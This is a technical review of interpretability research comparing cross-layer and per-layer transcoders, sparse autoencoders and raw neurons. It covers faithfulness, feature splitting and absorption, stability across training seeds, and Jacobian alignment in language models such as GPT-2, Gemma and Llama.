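If CLTs in real language models take shortcuts, early layers should have an unusually large share of the active features. Lange and colleagues trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLTs, L0 (the average number of active features) was often more than three times as high at layer 0 as in later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, which they also trained jointly, L0 was similar across layers.

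They then measured which layers contributed most to the top prediction in attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions grew roughly evenly with depth. With a public CLT, nearly all of them came from layers 0 and 1. (Lange and colleagues give the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another.)

The theory predicts both results, but neither proves that the CLTs are unfaithful. A CLT that correctly merged repeated copies of a feature would also shift activity towards early layers, since it would represent the feature once, where it first appears. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look the same as a shortcut that skips the layers in between.

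They also compared graphs for one prompt in detail. Gemma-2-2B has memorized the MIT software licence and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, two main groups of late-layer features together make "sell" almost certain. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs in general. This suggests that the model relies on general grammar with a small memorized correction. In the CLT graph, the features that promote "sell" connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere, which suggests that the model relies purely on memorization.

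Lange and colleagues found nothing in the CLT graph that corresponds to the present-tense features, but they have some evidence that these features are real. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them at a modest strength changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The underlying model therefore responds to these features outside the memorized text. Olah's toy model gives another reason to distrust the CLT's account, since the MIT licence is the kind of repeated text that a transcoder gains by memorizing. But the underlying model has also seen the licence many times, and may have memorized it in the way the CLT graph suggests.

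Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar discrepancy in their own graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders gave a path of length 7 consisting only of "Copenhagen" features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. In the per-layer graph, "Copenhagen" features also activate a "Denmark" feature, starting a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce one another. This chain does not appear in the CLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues state that if the underlying model contains the chain, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders.

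Shorter paths were one of Anthropic's main reasons for using cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A shorter path is easier to read and less likely to break because the transcoder missed a feature. On a sample prompt, the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61, while the per-layer graph scored 0.37. Switching to per-layer transcoders would make some intermediate steps visible but leave more of the graph unexplained. It would also not clearly improve overall faithfulness, because accuracy fell with depth for both types in Anthropic's perturbation tests.

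### How far the toy result reaches

The toy network has only 16 inputs, so memorizing all of them is easy. Lange and colleagues concede that lookup tables may be impractical in larger settings, where a CLT would then have to represent the intermediate steps. They also concede that the per-layer transcoders, rather than the CLT, could be wrong about the MIT licence, showing structure that isn't there when the model simply looks up the answer.

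In an online discussion of the work, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1. Such a test could miss the problem. A lookup feature for the worked example could be $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$. Four such features, one for each true combination, give the same answer as the two-step network for every input between −1 and 1, but they give the wrong answer when someone deletes $e$. The shortcut might be good enough for predicting what a model will output on new text, but not for finding out whether the model represents "Texas" on the way to "Austin", or for changing its behaviour by editing that step.

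Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy to try first is a separate penalty for each layer's decoder vector. They also suggest letting features write only to the next few layers. Jakob Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3, tried summing the per-layer lengths and found that this made little difference to how L0 was spread across layers and made the penalty harder to calibrate. His result weakens the case for separate penalties, but he measured only L0, not whether the circuits became more faithful. The tanh function may explain the result, since in the earlier example summing the lengths raises the penalty on the shared feature only from $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$ to $\tanh(4) \approx 1.00$, still far below the 3.05 for four separate features.

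### Greater-than and addition

Earlier work has partly explained some mechanisms in real language models. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained CLTs on the same model to see whether they would find the same mechanism, and reported the results in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Its best CLT had an L0 of 79 and matched 59% of tokens.

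The CLT's features were relevant to the task and often interpretable, but they broke the computation into different parts than the neurons did. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another feature affected the output only when the starting year ended in 11, and a third only for years ending in 06 to 14. One influential feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help determine which number is greater.

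This does not show that the CLT is unfaithful. Many narrow features could add up to the right function, which in Olah's terms would be a failure of simplicity. Goodfire also chose the features using only the 1711 prompt, and suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. For its comparison, Goodfire measured which years each feature promotes in isolation. That measure was designed for the model's own components and may not suit features with several output vectors.

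In a 2025 joint report on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind say they think the narrow features in this result probably arise because training rewards sparse transcoders. They see a similar ambiguity in rhyming. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. The model might really combine these rough rules, or the transcoder might have split one rule into pieces.

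Their main addition is that transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using operations that resemble trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show lookup-table features such as "_6 + _9". A transcoder may reproduce the right answer on every prompt without revealing the single rule behind all of them. This is partly because each graph covers one prompt, so it can trace how a model computes 57 + 39 but can't directly show how it computes $x + y$ in general.

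The helix is also an inference about the model, so comparing the CLT's features with it cannot show which account is right. Ameisen and colleagues regard the CLT's features as more and less precise versions of the same method. They also note that some important features, such as those for numbers starting with 95, do not fit the trigonometric description, which suggests that this description is also incomplete.

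### Recovering known neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) avoids this problem by training a language model whose units are readable from the start. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active on any token. Most neurons have a clear meaning, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

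Korznikov and colleagues trained a per-layer transcoder on the middle layer, with the same number of units and the same sparsity as the layer itself. The transcoder could therefore have copied the layer exactly. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer's output. For each real neuron, they found the learned feature with the most similar vector and averaged the cosine similarities:

| | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
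|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Similarity to neurons' output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Similarity to neurons' input vectors | 0.564 | – |

The transcoder came closer to the real neurons than the autoencoder did, including at other sparsity levels and with other training variants. Learning the computation therefore seems to recover a model's units better than learning the representation alone. But the transcoder's features still fell well short of matching the neurons, even though it reconstructed the output with an error of only 1%. The match was poorest for the input vectors, which determine when a neuron becomes active and therefore which edges an attribution graph would draw into it. For comparison, 8,192 random directions in this model's 256-dimensional space would score roughly 0.24. The shortfall is too large to be explained by the roughly 3.5% of the model's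 neurons that were almost never active.

The same average can come from a mixture of features that match closely and features that hardly match at all, and comparing single vectors does not show whether a whole circuit is right. The test also used one layer of a small model, so it could not detect skipped steps. It was otherwise unusually favourable to the transcoder, because the layer really was made of sparse units and the researchers knew how many there were.

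## Whether transcoder features are the model's own units

Korznikov and colleagues could compare a transcoder's features with neurons that were sparse and readable by design. Nobody has a known set of units to compare against in an ordinary language model, but researchers can still check whether a feature is active wherever its label applies, whether it reappears when they retrain the transcoder, and whether it matches anything in the MLP layer. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a network does not necessarily use a feature just because people can describe it well. They add that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

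### Feature splitting

Ameisen and colleagues tested for feature splitting, where several narrow features divide up one concept, using twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A general feature for saying "during" would have been active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. The features also seemed to become narrower as the CLT grew.

In a single graph, splitting is mostly an inconvenience, because one node becomes several similar nodes that researchers can usually recognize and join into a supernode. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a similar case in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, where one feature responded to words starting with a capital "L" and another to words starting with a lower-case "l". Anyone who wants a single "starts with L" feature can combine the two.

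Comparing prompts is harder. If two prompts have no "during" feature in common, their graphs suggest that Haiku reaches the word by separate mechanisms. That may be true, since there are different reasons to say "during", but the CLT may instead have split one mechanism into several features. Counting the CLT's features can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't examine Haiku's own computation.

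### Feature absorption

Feature absorption leaves a general feature inactive in some of the cases it would be expected to cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a "US cities" feature that is active for every US city except New York and Los Angeles, because those cities' own features already encode that they are in the US.

Chanin and colleagues introduced the idea and traced it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a vector $g$ represents "starts with S" and a vector $s$ represents everything else about the word "short". A dictionary can reconstruct the word's activation in two ways:

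$$\underbrace{g}_{\text{"starts with S"}} + \underbrace{s}_{\text{"short"}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{(g+s)}_{\text{"short"}}$$

Both are exact, but the second needs one active feature instead of two. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes $g$ and a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short". In a toy model with four true features, a sparse autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder's feature for the more general one did not activate when both were present.

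The same thing happened in an autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. A feature that seemed to track words starting with "S" did not activate on "short", although the model could name the word's first letter. A "short" feature pointed only weakly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active as the first feature normally was, so it supplied a similar amount of that information. Ablating the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the feature's "starts with S" component. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not seem to solve the problem.

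Absorption can mislead readers about the mechanism even when the arithmetic of the graph is right. Suppose an "American place" feature receives these inputs on two prompts (the numbers are invented):

| City in the prompt | Edge from the city's own feature | Edge from "US cities" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| New York | 1.2 | – | 1.2 |

The underlying model may process both cities in the same way, even though the second graph suggests that it handles New York as a special case, without the general concept. A reader can see and group the extra nodes that splitting adds, but the graph gives no sign that absorption has removed one. An ordinary perturbation test would not reveal the missing node either, because inhibiting "New York" would lower "American place" as predicted, and "US cities" is already at zero. To detect the absorption, researchers would have to remove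 only the general direction from the specific feature, as Chanin and colleagues did.

The evidence on absorption in transcoders is mixed. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) that transcoder features were easier to interpret than autoencoder features but showed similar absorption, though the absorption results were noisy. Shabalin and Piotrowski state briefly that neither splitting nor absorption appeared by default in the transcoders they studied. Either problem could still occur in Haiku's much larger CLT, and the "during" test showed splitting there.

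### Retraining with a different seed

If features were the model's own units, two equally good training runs should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the features of two runs as closely as possible and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other run.

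Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on an MLP layer of the small open model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, so interpretability did not guarantee that a feature would appear in another run.

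Larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs than smaller ones. One might expect the opposite if the model had more features than a dictionary can hold, so that each run could find a different selection of real ones. Autoencoders that kept a fixed number of features active were also less stable than those trained with an older sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a definitive list of what the model uses.

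In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface forms. Different runs still find the same small subspace for the unstable features, but they divide it into different features. If this also holds for transcoders, a group of nodes in a graph could represent something real even though the boundaries between the nodes are arbitrary.

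### Features that copy neurons

In an October 2026 paper, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the stable features of transcoders often correspond to single MLP neurons. Piotrowski works at Anthropic, Shabalin was an Anthropic Fellow, and the company's fellowship programme supported the work.

The researchers studied 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A neuron in these models can have a strongly positive or strongly negative activation, and it responds to a different input direction in each case, so they treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder closely matched the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

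Neuron features made up a small share of most dictionaries but a large share of the active features in late layers. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B, they were 7.2% of one transcoder's features but 53% of its active ones. Across the 13 transcoders, their share of active features ranged from 14% to 59% and was at least 43% in nine. They also made up about 40% or more of attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers, compared with at most 33% in the first third.

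To measure stability, the researchers trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In a dictionary of one million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units when each sign counts separately. The smallest dictionary, with 32,000 features, had 9,800 stable features, so increasing the size to a million only slightly more than doubled the number. Neuron features made up 7,600 of the stable features in the smallest dictionary and 10,500 in the largest.

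These transcoders kept a fixed number of features active, and many of their other features stayed close to their random starting directions, so the instability of those features may partly reflect incomplete training. With JumpReLU, the activation function in Anthropic's CLTs, a dictionary of 262,000 features had 67,000 stable ones, of which at most 13,000 could be neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the other stable features represent. This is a large gap because those features might correspond to real combinations of neurons.

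### Jacobian alignment

A feature that combines several neurons could still describe the layer's computation correctly. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians, which Olah had proposed matching during training. Each active feature $f$ contributes the product of its decoder vector $d_f$ and encoder vector $e_f$ to the transcoder's Jacobian. Alignment is the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP layer's Jacobian, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers:

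$$J_{transcoder} = \sum_{f\ \mathrm{active}} d_f e_f^{\top} \qquad \mathrm{alignment} = \frac{\langle J_{MLP}, J_{transcoder} \rangle_F}{\lVert J_{MLP} \rVert_F\, \lVert J_{transcoder} \rVert_F}$$

The two matrices in Olah's memorization example, the 3 × 3 identity matrix and a matrix of ones, would have an alignment of $3/(\sqrt{3} \times 3) \approx 0.58$, although the two layers' outputs were identical.

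For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the results were:

| Transcoder features included | Alignment with the MLP layer |
|---|---|
| All active features | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All other features | about 0.05 |

Most other layers showed the same pattern. The other features contributed almost nothing to matching how the layer's output changes with its input.

A transcoder should not be expected to reach a perfect score of 1, because a few dozen active features cannot reproduce the Jacobian of a layer with thousands of neurons, and Olah argued that a good transcoder should leave out some of it anyway. But sparsity explains only part of why the score was 0.3. When the researchers kept only the layer's most active neurons, matching the transcoder's number of active features, alignment in late layers was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

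The measure also somewhat favours neuron features, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron, and a feature that copies a very active neuron matches one of the largest terms. A feature that correctly combined several neurons should still match part of the sum, so the 0.05 is evidence against most of the other features. But the measure covers only very small changes to the input, not changes large enough to switch features on or off, as in many of Anthropic's interventions. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test faithfulness under such interventions.

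### Removing the addition features

Arithmetic offers a more direct test. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in layer 18. When Shabalin and Piotrowski set these neurons to zero, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 23.6%. They also found 87 features in an open transcoder that write to the same small subspace as the neurons. Removing those features' contributions lowered accuracy to 30.6%.

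The researchers attribute this effect to neuron features, but their detailed results are less clear. Only 63 of the 87 features closely matched the neurons, and removing those alone lowered accuracy to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard them as artefacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy by about 45 percentage points more than removing only the 63. The two groups may be partly redundant, in which case removing either one alone would understate its importance. The experiment is good evidence that the transcoder found the right part of the layer, but weaker evidence that only its neuron features matter.

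### Cross-layer features

Most of these results come from per-layer transcoders, whereas Anthropic's best-known graphs use cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In a preliminary analysis of two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much of each feature's output goes to layers after the one it reads from. Features that sent more of their output to later layers were less similar to neurons, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models.

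They suggest that the cross-layer connections may therefore be unfaithful, which would fit the skipped steps that Lange and colleagues found. But a CLT feature that correctly merges work repeated across several layers would also look unlike any single neuron in the first of those layers. One would expect the correlation in either case. The researchers did not measure the Jacobian alignment of CLTs.

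### What transcoders find that neurons miss

Besides having lower reconstruction error, transcoders separate narrow concepts that neurons mix together. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0% for neurons. The advantage depended heavily on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was only 2.6% with an ordinary transcoder and 21.7% with one trained to learn features at several levels of detail.

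In another case, Gemma 3 4B responded to the Russian word for "red" with three neurons that each had several meanings, while some transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a clean "red" feature. Such features could represent real combinations that the model uses, or they could be convenient summaries of common text. The researchers are unsure how far the original model represents them. Olah's memorizing feature was a similarly convenient unit that the layer itself did not have.

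The main study covered dense base models, which use all their MLP neurons on every token and have not been trained as assistants. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the MLP neurons. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons identified 20.1% of the word pairs, so the comparison with transcoders may differ there.

### Circuits built from raw neurons

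Researchers can avoid the question of whether transcoder features are real by tracing circuits through the model's neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) does this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must choose between forms such as "is" and "are". About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost fully when the researchers set the other neurons to their average activations. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same performance.

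Earlier comparisons often treated each coordinate of an MLP layer's output as a neuron. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the layer, which made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's influence more accurately, using a linear approximation of the model for each prompt. They ran the final tests on the original model, with no reconstruction errors because the neurons are already part of it.

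They then repeated the Dallas example in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as Haiku's supernodes, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron usually switched the top answer from the capital to the state. This is independent evidence that language models can answer such questions in two steps, and that the pattern is not merely a product of cross-layer transcoders, though it does not confirm the particular features in Haiku's graph.

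Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse than transcoders on all their measures. But they set neurons below a fixed activation threshold to zero, and Arora and colleagues argue that it is fairer to keep the tracing method and replace only the features with neurons. Neurons may also be useful in newer architectures. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Tigges and colleagues that found evidence of sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

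Neurons are certain to exist in the model, but it can still be unclear what they mean. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably less interpretable across their full range of activations. A label based on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly may therefore be wrong on a prompt where the neuron is only moderately active.
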